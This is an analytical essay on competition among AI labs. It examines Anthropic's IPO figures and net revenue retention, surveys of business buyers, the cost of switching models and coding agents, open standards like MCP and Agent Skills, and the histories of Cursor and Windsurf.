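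Anthropic's office products earn much less per person. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. This fits Ramp's finding that engineering teams account for most of the spending. A small part of revenue may also come from customers with no interest in the product. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers who broke its terms, and Fried reports that some outside experts think many of them were querying Claude to train other models.

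Anthropic's prospectus describes a developer platform that offers customers the same building blocks Anthropic uses for its own applications, so rivals can buy many of the parts they would need to imitate its harness, Claude Code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That warning concerns the speed of model development, not the loss of a lead in products. It is also not a forecast, since companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus.

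OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, noted in August that analysts relied on payment data because neither lab was publicly listed or disclosed its finances. Ramp's figures for OpenAI's share combine payments for Codex, ChatGPT and the API, so they can't show how many businesses pay because of Codex.

### Why 900% retention does not prove loyalty

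Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, according to the prospectus figures reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Net revenue retention is what last year's customers pay now divided by what they paid then, with those who left counted as zero. In June, PitchBook had conservatively estimated it at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

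Suppose ten customers pay a company $10 each. A year later, five have left and the other five pay $180 each. The company now receives $900 from a group that used to pay $100, so its net revenue retention is 900%, even though half its customers have left.

Let *d* be the share of last year's revenue that came from customers who have since left, and let *g* be the factor by which the remaining customers have increased their spending. Net revenue retention is then:

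*R* = (1 − *d*) × *g*

Retention of 900% means *R* is 9. That could mean that nobody left and spending grew ninefold, or that customers who accounted for half the revenue left and the rest spent 18 times as much. Gross retention, which excludes increases in spending, would distinguish these cases.

A lab's share of a customer's AI budget can also fall while the customer keeps buying from it. For example, a company might have spent $100 last year, all of it with Anthropic, and now spend $1,800, half with Anthropic and half with OpenAI. Anthropic's retention on this customer would be 900%, but its share of the customer's budget would have fallen from 100% to 50%. Such cases may be quite common, since at least half of the AI buyers in Ramp's sample pay both labs.

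A ninefold increase is also less unusual than it sounds, because spending on AI has grown so fast. In Kharazian's data, a typical firm's AI spending grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year, which multiplies it by about 12.7 over twelve months. By month eighteen, growth has slowed to 6.8% a month, which would multiply spending by only 2.2 over a year. Anthropic's figure lies between the two, so ordinary growth among fairly new customers could produce it without any special loyalty. The figure should also fall steeply as those customers mature, even if all of them stay.

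Some of the growth may not last because the customers didn't plan it. The Decoder reported in the spring that Uber had already spent its 2026 AI budget, according to its chief technology officer. Overspending by a customer raises its supplier's retention only until the customer's finance department notices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an early Anthropic investor who said companies were realizing how much they spend on Claude.

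The figure is more informative about where Anthropic's growth came from. If it covers all revenue and compares the third quarters of the two years, last year's customers paid about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion in the latest quarter, and new customers paid the rest. Nearly three-quarters of revenue would then have come from customers who had already tried Claude and later bought far more of it. They must have found it useful, though a rival's agent might have served them just as well.

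### Model releases and product releases

A lab's share of customers should rise after it releases whatever attracts them, whether that is a new product or a new model. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose by 3.6 percentage points to 7% in March 2025, its largest monthly gain up to that autumn. Anthropic had released Claude Code as a research preview in February, but it released a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same day, so either could have brought in the new customers.

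Later that year, overall adoption stalled even though Claude Code was available throughout. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reports that the share of businesses paying for AI stayed at 45% in November 2025. It notes that the rise earlier in the year coincided with a big improvement in models, and suggests that the effect of that improvement had faded. Anthropic still gained 0.8 points that month while OpenAI lost one, so Claude Code may have helped Anthropic take a larger part of a market that had stopped growing.

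Anthropic's share then more than doubled, from about 15% in November to 34.4% in April. In January it launched a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. According to the prospectus, Cowork gained users faster than Claude Code did at the same point after its launch. But Cowork started from a much larger customer base, and Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 that winter. A leading lab releases a model about every eight weeks, so nearly every product launch comes soon after a new model, and monthly data can't separate the effects of the two.

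The third quarter of 2026 comes closer to a test, because rivals' models improved while Anthropic still had a popular harness. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, down from 144% growth in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a weak period in the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. He writes that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Kitson reported in the same period that OpenAI was regaining ground among Ramp's businesses. If Mowshowitz is right, Claude Code could not sustain the earlier growth rate once the models inside it seemed weaker.

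But Mowshowitz also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data, which is a condition of the product, not an ability of the model. He also notes claims that usage dips in the summer. In Ramp's data, customers mature, which would slow growth even if every model were excellent.

Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price reductions and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. The slowdown also looks much smaller in dollars. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third, or $6.0 billion with the price cuts added back.

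Anthropic's revenue also kept growing, and its share of Ramp's businesses rose from 34.4% in April to 43.7% in September, though some of that rise may have come in May and June, before the weak quarter began. If customers simply followed the best model, Anthropic would probably have lost a good deal of business during several months of weaker models, especially as so much of its revenue is not under contract. OpenAI's share rose by nearly as much, which suggests that many companies responded to better GPT models by adding OpenAI and keeping Anthropic.

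Spending seems to move between the labs more quickly than accounts do. In October, businesses in Ramp's data spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens than in September and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. In November, spending on OpenAI fell by 6.2% and spending on Anthropic rose by 5.5%. Sacra likewise describes companies using both labs and moving work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. This suggests that short-term shifts come from differences between models, although Sacra gives no figures. The November change doesn't show whether the model or the application was responsible, because by then Anthropic had both a newer model, Opus 5.5, and a new application that merged Cowork with its chat product.

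Revenue is an imperfect guide to these shifts because a lab's sales can fall while its models do more work. According to the prospectus, Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so a customer who moved to the new model would have to run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same.

Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, is a clearer case because a product release seems to have mattered on its own. Spellbook had been buying Claude through the API. After Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Claude had not become worse at reading contracts. A lab that launches a product can therefore lose some customers who build on its model, and the new product has to earn enough to replace that revenue.

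A lead in products doesn't seem to keep new competitors out either. The share of businesses on Ramp paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI is following Anthropic's path, first with a coding agent and then with a popular general-purpose agent. Most of these businesses may be adding a supplier rather than replacing one, but each new supplier gives them another price to bargain with.

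### ChatGPT, Gemini and consumer habit

Anthropic leads OpenAI among businesses that use Ramp but is far behind among consumers. The research firm Emarketer forecasts that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% will use Gemini and only 5.4% will use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. These forecasts cover one country and include people who never pay. ChatGPT and Gemini also have large audiences worldwide. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, Sacra reports, and the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users. The Gemini figure includes people who open the app only once a month, so the two apps may not be equally popular.

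Model quality probably doesn't explain a sevenfold gap between ChatGPT and Claude, because engineers who spend large sums on AI choose both labs' models. Habit is a better explanation, since ChatGPT introduced many people to AI chat and satisfied users have little reason to compare it with anything else. Switching would take most of them almost no money or effort, so ChatGPT's lead shows that a product can keep its users without strong lock-in. The lead is weak evidence about harnesses, though, because an ordinary conversation needs much less software around the model than a coding job does.

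Gemini's numbers show how much distribution can help. Google can build Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software to reach people who never set out to choose an AI product. After OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and cheapest versions, Anthropic tried to set Claude apart with a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep it ad-free.

The number of users also overstates how much a large audience is worth. Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in a quarter with a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience, because a business that gives work to agents may pay thousands of times as much as someone with a free or $20 account. OpenAI had by far the larger consumer audience when Anthropic overtook it among Ramp's businesses, so consumer familiarity was not enough to keep it ahead. Consumer habit could still influence what businesses buy if employees ask for the product they use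 at home.

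## Surveys of buyers and the work of changing products

Habits people form at home seem to influence what their employers buy. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in spring 2025 and found that many had bought the business version of ChatGPT because employees already loved it (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*). However, Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures, which runs the other widely quoted surveys, invests in Anthropic.

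### Why buyers choose and leave

When Menlo asked in 2024 why companies moved to a new model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance (quoted in Willison, 2024). In its 2025 survey, 61% cited performance as a reason for changing provider, 36% price and 22% security and compliance (heise, *Changing of the guard*). The two questions may have differed, so the change could be smaller than it looks. The 2025 respondents were people who build applications on models, so their answers are weak evidence of why someone picks Claude Code over Codex.

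Buyers of finished products give different reasons. Andreessen Horowitz's next survey covered 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that 65% preferred to buy from an existing supplier when they could. The executives cited trust, integration with their other systems and simpler purchasing. All three reasons support the adoption claim because none is a property of the model.

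In coding, though, buyers have moved their money to newer suppliers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the firm's latest report on business AI, estimates that annual spending on the labs' coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. On those figures, the labs' share of the coding market rose from about 22% to 71%. The report draws on a Morning Consult survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers in September 2026, according to the reporter 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. In software for IT departments, by contrast, established companies take 91% of the spending.

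Developers who can choose their own tools seem to change them quickly. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites an early 2026 survey of 906 readers of The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. Claude Code was the most-used tool and had overtaken GitHub Copilot within eight months of its release. Codex, which had not appeared in the previous survey, was already used 60% as much as Cursor. Yet GitHub Copilot was still the leading coding product among the large companies that Andreessen Horowitz surveyed that winter. The newsletter's readers are probably keener on new tools than most developers, and company purchasing may also delay changes that individuals would make quickly.

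Some customers stay because they haven't tried anything else. In an earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey, developers' net promoter score (the share who would recommend a product minus the share who would not) for Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they tried Cursor. A company that measures satisfaction only among customers who have used no other product may therefore overestimate how safe its position is.

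### The 81% figure

People often cite Andreessen Horowitz's January 2026 survey in arguments about multi-homing. It found that 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Messer's chart describes these companies as "running" that many, but the survey question covered models "in testing or production", which is a much looser standard. The survey also found that 44% of companies had Anthropic's models in production and about 63% had them in testing or production, so roughly three in ten of the companies counted as Anthropic users were only testing its models.

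The 13-point rise is also uncertain. If both surveys had sampled 100 companies at random, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, and the rise would be barely statistically significant. Wang and colleagues did not sample at random, and they warn that companies with more advanced AI projects may be over-represented.

Usage records can distinguish models in production from models being tested. *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (Knowles, 2026) reports that 69% of the companies in data from Datadog, which sells monitoring software, ran three or more models in production. However, Datadog counted models, not suppliers, so a company that used three sizes of GPT model would be included in the 69%.

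Most companies that start using a second AI lab's products seem to keep using the first's. An Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 businesses, reported by SaaStr, asked whether they used a supplier and planned to continue. The share who said yes for Claude rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026, while the share for OpenAI fell only from a peak of 62% in September 2025 to 56%.

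These companies may still find it hard to drop either lab. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that companies bought from several labs mainly because their models were good at different things, and less to avoid lock-in. A company that uses Claude for code and GPT for customer support may find it just as hard to move either job as a company with one supplier would.

The median company also uses three orchestration platforms to coordinate its agents, according to *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026). Buyers want flexibility, and many don't trust a supplier's security and permission controls enough to do without their own.

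Companies may have an AI agent platform without using it as their main one. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an August survey by the news site VentureBeat. Of the 75 companies with OpenAI's platform, 52 used it as their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's. The ranking of suppliers is unreliable because the 169 respondents chose to take part, and the most popular platform changed from Anthropic's to Microsoft's to OpenAI's over three months as the sample changed. But the survey does show that counting a company's suppliers can hide its dependence on one of them for most of its work.

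### Changing the model inside a product

A Cursor user can pick another lab's model from a menu and keep everything else, but a company that has built its own application around a model has to test the replacement and fix whatever breaks. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) described switching between labs as relatively easy but rare. In its survey of 150 technical decision-makers that summer, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same lab, 23% had not changed models in the past year and 11% had switched labs.

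A more recent survey suggests that replacing a model is often hard. VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a working application in the past year while keeping the rest of it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said yes. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and 13% needed almost none. In 45% of cases, performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or it went back to the old model.

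VentureBeat did not ask separately about switching labs and upgrading to a newer model from the same lab. If upgrades also take weeks, a company can't avoid the work by staying with one lab, because labs eventually retire old models. That would weaken lock-in, since a company that has to retest its application anyway can try a rival's model at the same time.

Much of the work of switching comes from adjustments made to suit the old model. One executive told Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI" and that checking agents' quality took a lot of engineering time. In an agent with many steps, a small change in one step can disrupt later steps. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a company's own examples, adds to the work because the company has to repeat it for each new model. PayPal decided to fine-tune less partly for this reason.

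Whether switching models is worth the work depends heavily on how much an application spends on its model. Suppose switching costs $20,000 in engineers' time and the new model is 25% cheaper. An application that spends $4,000 a month on its model would take 20 months to recover the cost, by which time the labs would have released many newer models, while one that spends $400,000 a month would recover it in six days. A lab is therefore most likely to lose its largest workloads to a cheaper rival, while many small ones will stay where their developers first put them.

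### Changing the product

A team that switches coding agents usually changes the model and the harness together, and also has to deal with everything it has built around the old product. Lee and colleagues cite a study of five coding tools that found eight ways for users to configure them, but all five tools supported only two of the eight.

| What the team has built | Open format | What carries over | What the team must redo |
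|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | AGENTS.md | Nearly all the text | Advice written for the old model's weaknesses |
| Skills (written procedures) | Agent Skills | The files, unchanged | Tests of whether the new agent uses them |
| Hooks | None, though Codex copied Claude Code's names | Many of the scripts | Triggers that the new harness lacks or handles differently |
| Connectors | Model Context Protocol | The connector itself | Logins and approvals for each service |
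| Saved agents | None | The written instructions | Tool lists, model choices and limits |
| Memory | None | Text that the user can copy out | Anything the old product stored but did not show |
| Permissions | None | The policy as people understand it | Every rule, with tests |
| Security approval | None | Some of the paperwork | The review of the new supplier |
| Staff habits | None | General skill with agents | Commands, shortcuts and a sense of when to trust the agent |

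The items near the top are mostly text files, and a developer could move them in an hour or two. Permissions are much harder to move because a mistake can let an agent delete or publish something. The products also differ in which features they build in. Pi, for example, leaves permission prompts and subagents to extensions, so a team coming from Claude Code would first have to find or write replacements. Claude Code and Pi have a setting for adding a line to the system prompt, but in Codex the user has to replace all the built-in instructions.

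Individual developers rarely need a security review or a managed policy, so most of the work of changing products is, for them, in the first few rows. That may be why the newsletter's readers changed tools much faster than large companies did.

### Open standards

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way to connect agents to outside services. A company that wants agents to use its database writes a small program called an MCP server. When a session starts, the harness retrieves the name, description and required inputs of each tool from the server and adds them to the text that the model receives. If the model calls a tool, the harness passes the call to the server, which does the work and returns the result.

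Without a standard, every pairing of a harness with a service would need a separate connector, so five harnesses and 20 services would need 100. With MCP, each harness and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 25.

AGENTS.md is an agreed name for the file where a project keeps its instructions for coding agents. OpenAI and several other toolmakers introduced it in August 2025. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md instead, but that file can be a single line pointing to AGENTS.md. Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a short description and a procedure, such as how the team prepares a release. Also in December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP and OpenAI gave AGENTS.md to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after many shared software projects.

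Anthropic was not the market leader when it released MCP, a standard that makes it easier for customers to leave. In the passage that Willison quotes from the same month, Menlo put OpenAI's share of the business market at 34% and Anthropic's at 24%. Easier switching can help a challenger because it has fewer customers to lose than the leader and more to win. Messer recalls that Microsoft made it easy to bring old WordPerfect files into its own word processor, which helped it compete with that popular rival.

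A standard can also benefit a leading lab when other companies write thousands of connectors for free, because connectors are complements to its agent, much as cheap computers were to Microsoft's software. A standard can also reassure buyers who expect a low price now to rise later. In VentureBeat's August survey, 28% of respondents said their main concern about letting a model provider control their agents was inflexibility across models and tools, and another 16% said it was lock-in. A supplier that makes part of its product portable may win some of these customers without giving up much, because permissions and approvals still don't transfer to other products.

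### When a skill moves but the agent ignores it

A portable skill is useful only if the new agent loads it. All four harnesses in *Skill Roulette* (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi) first give the model only each skill's name and description. The model must request the full procedure and may do the task without it. Claude Code and OpenCode have a dedicated tool for loading skills, while in Codex and Pi the model opens the skill like any other file. The harnesses also keep skills in different folders, which is quick to fix.

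Lee and colleagues plan to test how often this happens with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in each of the four harnesses. They published their design in November 2026, before running the 20,400 trials, so there are no results yet. In the basic test, the agent gets a task and four skills, one of which clearly fits. Each model will do four such tasks 60 times each in every harness. If an agent loaded the right skill in all 60 trials in one harness and 54 in another, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

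The researchers will revise the tasks and skills until Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code loads the right skill every time in a preliminary test. This gives Claude Code an advantage, but it closely resembles the position of a team that has refined its skills in Claude Code and is considering switching to another product. The advantage would be a flaw if the study were meant to rank the harnesses.

One reason to expect some difference is that the same skill description will reach the model with very different amounts of other text. In a small pilot, the first request to Sonnet 5.5 contained about 19,400 tokens in Claude Code and 2,300 in Pi. Small losses would also add up when a task requires several skills. If an agent loads each of four necessary skills 95% of the time, independently, it loads all four in 81% of tasks. At 60%, it loads all four in only 13%.

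Some skills may not work well even before a team changes products. Lee and colleagues cite a test of 600 existing skills in which 64 had descriptions that did not prompt the agent to load them. Another study they cite found skills in only 547 of about 40,600 public projects, so most teams with public code probably had few to move.

### Memory and chat history

People who use a chat assistant at home have much less to rebuild. The main thing they could lose is what the assistant has stored about them, such as their job, their family and how they like answers written. ChatGPT and Claude let users download their past conversations from the settings menu, and Google lets them export Gemini activity through Takeout, its service for downloading personal data.

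By March 2026, Anthropic and Google both offered tools that made it easier to bring this information into a new assistant. The user gives the old assistant a ready-made prompt asking it to list what it has stored, then pastes the list into Claude or Gemini. Gemini also accepts an uploaded archive of old chats. A ChatGPT user can do something similar by hand, pasting in a list and asking ChatGPT to remember it.

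A model writes the list of memories to transfer, so it can leave things out or get them wrong. Users also have to set up custom assistants and links to other accounts again. Still, most people could move what matters in a few minutes, so memory is a weak explanation for ChatGPT's large lead among consumers.

### Old work and new work

Separating new work from existing work helps reconcile multi-homing with the difficulty of switching. A company with accounts at three labs can give its next project to any of them while leaving its existing applications where they are. The switching cost, *s* in the condition for staying with a supplier, is then close to zero for the new project and perhaps weeks of engineering for an existing application.

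For now, new work matters more than customers switching suppliers because the market is growing fast. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on using AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, so about 81% of the latest figure is new. Suppliers can win or lose much of this new spending without any customer leaving. Google's share of spending on model APIs fell from 21% to 9%, but if that market grew as fast as the total, Google's API sales more than doubled.

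Existing suppliers have an advantage in winning new spending, as Anthropic's high net revenue retention suggests, because customers often give more work to an agent they already have. But the labs' coding agents took most of their market within a year, even though many of their customers must already have had GitHub Copilot or something like it. Those customers could add Claude Code without removing the old product, so they could delay or avoid most of the work of switching.

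Switching costs would matter more if growth slowed. If spending rose by only 20% a year, a sixth of each year's spending would be new, and a supplier that wanted to grow quickly would have to persuade companies to move work that already ran well elsewhere. Companies changing products would have to rewrite permissions, repeat security reviews and retrain staff, and the open formats do little to help with those tasks.

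## Histories of individual companies and products

In 2025 and 2026, the makers of three well-known coding products, Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Code, lost a supplier, changed owner or had their code exposed. Surveys and payment records rarely show how such events affect a product.

### Cursor on its own

Anysphere began in 2022 with a plan to build models for mechanical engineers, but its four founders knew too little about the field and switched to a code editor, Cursor. Cursor relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for most of its abilities. Sulat's *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months* puts Cursor's annualized revenue at about $1 million in December 2023. The next three figures come from a Forbes article reproduced in QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), and the last comes from ABI Research, which calls it a reported number.

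| Date | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | $1 million |
| Start of 2025 | $100 million |
| November 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| February 2026 | Over $2 billion |
| June 2026 | $4 billion |

Cursor's revenue doubled about every ten weeks until February 2026. This growth is good evidence for the adoption claim, because customers could have bought the same models from the labs. But Cursor also had its own fast coding models, so it was never only a layer over other companies' work. Some of the growth also came from low prices, because Cursor sold consumer subscriptions at a loss.

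Cursor's suppliers then became its rivals. Early in 2025 Anthropic called Cursor, then its largest customer, to preview a new tool named Claude Code. The tool ran in a terminal with a minimal interface and didn't look like much of a threat to an editor. A year later its annualized revenue was $2.5 billion, more than Cursor's.

A better model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, caused much of the harm to Cursor. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had described the editor as a kind of Google Docs for programmers, in which a person and a model revise code together. Over the 2025 holidays, employees tried Opus 4.5 and found that developers no longer had to review every line it wrote. On January 5 the company held a meeting titled "War Time" and made building the best coding model its top priority. Customers could use Opus 4.5 in Cursor, so they didn't have to leave to get it. But the model made it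 more attractive to use a product that lets developers hand over a whole job, and Claude Code already did that.

Some Cursor customers left, including more than 90 employees of Valon, a mortgage servicing start-up, who cancelled their subscriptions in February and moved to Claude Code. Yet Cursor's revenue doubled in the three months to February, and a person familiar with the business told Forbes that it had lost only one or two enterprise customers. That matches the surveys, in which individual developers and small firms switch tools much faster than large companies.

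Cursor also had to buy tokens from a competitor, Anthropic, that sold them far more cheaply inside its own product. QOSHE reports, citing people who had seen cost analyses, that a subscriber to the $200 monthly Claude Code plan could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025 and about $5,000 by early 2026. A company that pays for Claude by the token would lose money if it offered heavy users the same deal. The first estimate comes from inside Cursor, and both assume subscribers who use the plan to its limit, but even a much smaller discount would be hard for a reseller to match.

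### Open weights as a way out

Cursor tried to escape this pressure by making its own Composer models from open weights. About 20 researchers worked on them in early 2026. Composer 1.5 became the second most popular model on the platform and cost Cursor much less than Anthropic's large models.

When Cursor announced Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that the model had started as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Moonshot employees worked this out, and Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks as part of an authorized commercial partnership.

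It is harder to say how much of Composer is Cursor's own work. An employee said that only about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from the base model. For the next version, Cursor's *Composer* page says that 85% of the computing went into Cursor's additional training. But these percentages don't show how much of the model's value came from Cursor. Without Kimi, Cursor would have had to train a model with about a trillion parameters from scratch, which it had never done. Composer 2.5's results against GPT-5.5 were mixed. It scored two points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and about one point lower than GPT-5.5's top setting on Cursor's own benchmark, but it trailed by 13 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 69.3% against 82.7%.

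Open weights let Cursor replace part of what it bought from the labs, but not the best models, which its customers wanted for hard work. To replace those, Cursor needed far more computing power, which SpaceX had.

### The sale to SpaceX

By then, SpaceX had absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, which makes the Grok models. On April 21, 2026, SpaceX announced an agreement under which it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*.

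Each side had what the other lacked. Tunguz notes that the weekly volume of xAI's models had fallen 90% from its peak, while Cursor had millions of developers but bought its models from competitors. WTOP (2026) reports that SpaceX pointed to Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers". In its statement on joining SpaceX, Cursor emphasized computing and described itself as gaining access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world.

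The companies signed a binding agreement in June, days after SpaceX's shares began trading (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares, and the number Cursor's owners received depended on the average share price over seven trading days (Quartz, 2026). The merger took effect on August 14 (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*), and Anysphere became a SpaceX subsidiary.

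OpenAI responded two weeks later in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, announcing that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide future ones, including its forthcoming Astra. It said this was because it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The violation was *distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs.

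*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the research firm IDC, identifies a commercial motive as well. It argues that the decision strengthens Codex by removing a leading alternative harness for OpenAI's models. It also treats distillation as a serious risk because Cursor produces many outputs on debugging, code review and tool use, though nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing them. Either motive would lead to the same decision, so we can't infer from the decision which one mattered more.

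Cursor users could keep using supported OpenAI models with their own API keys. But Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that a personal key can't replace everything, because several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on access that runs through Cursor. The cutoff didn't happen on time, and OpenAI's models were still available in early December under an extension with no announced end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

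Anthropic kept supplying Claude to Cursor. It has a reason to stay on good terms with Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, which leases computing capacity to Anthropic (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Cursor may also be too large a customer to drop.

On November 30 SpaceX renamed Cursor, which it had bought, "Grok Build", the name of its existing coding tool for the terminal. The editor kept Cursor's harness, and SpaceX moved its terminal tool onto that harness too, replacing the tool's own. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) credits the harness for Cursor's popularity. SpaceX presumably thought Cursor's harness was better, although running one harness is also cheaper than maintaining two.

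The product still supports other labs' models, and its terminal version runs models from Anthropic and Google as well as several open-weight ones. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports that the terminal version can also import Claude Code's settings and continue sessions from Claude Code and Codex. It also says that a small team used agents to rewrite the product's agent window in weeks, after expecting it to take months. If that is typical, the code of a good interface is getting easier to reproduce.

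### What Cursor's history supports

Cursor brought in $608 million for SpaceX between August 14 and the end of September, 凤凰网 reports. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be about $4.6 billion, roughly 15% above the reported figure for June. Revenue had doubled in the four months before June. Annualized figures from the press aren't strictly comparable with revenue in audited-style accounts, but growth seems to have slowed a lot over the summer. OpenAI's withdrawal can't explain much of the slowdown, because it had only been announced and Cursor still had the existing GPT models.

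Cursor had more than $4 billion of annual revenue, most of it from a product that ran on other companies' models, which suggests that a harness can be a competitive advantage. But Cursor, which had perhaps the best-known independent harness, decided that it needed its own model and a great deal of computing power, and gave up its independence to get them. This suggests that the harness alone wasn't enough. The sale doesn't settle the question, because the $60 billion price was about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor the previous November, and owners might accept such an offer even if their business were perfectly secure.

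Cursor's history supports the claims about performance and adoption more strongly than the claim about competitive advantage. Customers valued the product, and SpaceX seems to have valued the harness, but neither the product nor the harness protected Cursor from a supplier that could sell the same tokens for less or stop selling them.

### Windsurf

Windsurf, another AI code editor, went through the same thing faster a year earlier. In May 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. In early June Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for customers it could expect to keep.

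OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf collapsed in July. On July 11 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the researchers in a deal worth about $2.4 billion that included a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Three days later Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company for an undisclosed price. Cognition got the product, the brand, most of the staff and a business with about $82 million in annualized revenue and more than 350 corporate customers. Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access to Claude.

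Windsurf is a rare case in which different buyers took the people and the product. Google paid about 80% of OpenAI's reported price but did not get the customers, the brand or exclusive rights to the code. This suggests that most of Windsurf's value lay in a few people and what they knew. But Google may also have paid extra to keep those people away from OpenAI, and part of the money went to investors, who would have expected a return however the company was divided.

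Google released a coding product called Antigravity that November. Mohan's team, which had already built one good harness, helped build it in four months, though they also had a licence to the old technology and Google's Gemini models to work with. Cognition kept selling Windsurf alongside Devin. In September 2026, IDC listed several important coding platforms, including Antigravity and Devin but not Windsurf. Windsurf may have become less important, or Devin may just be Cognition's better-known brand.

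It is hard to tell how much losing Claude hurt Windsurf, because the restriction lasted only about six weeks and customers also didn't know during that time who would own the product. The episode shows more clearly that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue from Windsurf once a rival was about to own it. Anthropic did not restrict Cursor in the same way. IDC takes the contrast as a sign that SpaceX's computing influenced the decision about Cursor. That is plausible, but Cursor was also a much bigger business than Windsurf had been.

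### The exposure of Claude Code's source

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its harness, Claude Code. Version 2.1.88 included a *source map*, a file that lets a reader turn a finished program's scrambled code back into what the programmers wrote. According to cloudmagazin (2026), this happened because someone forgot one line of configuration. *Inside Claude Code* recounts that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, found the file, decoded it and posted the result.

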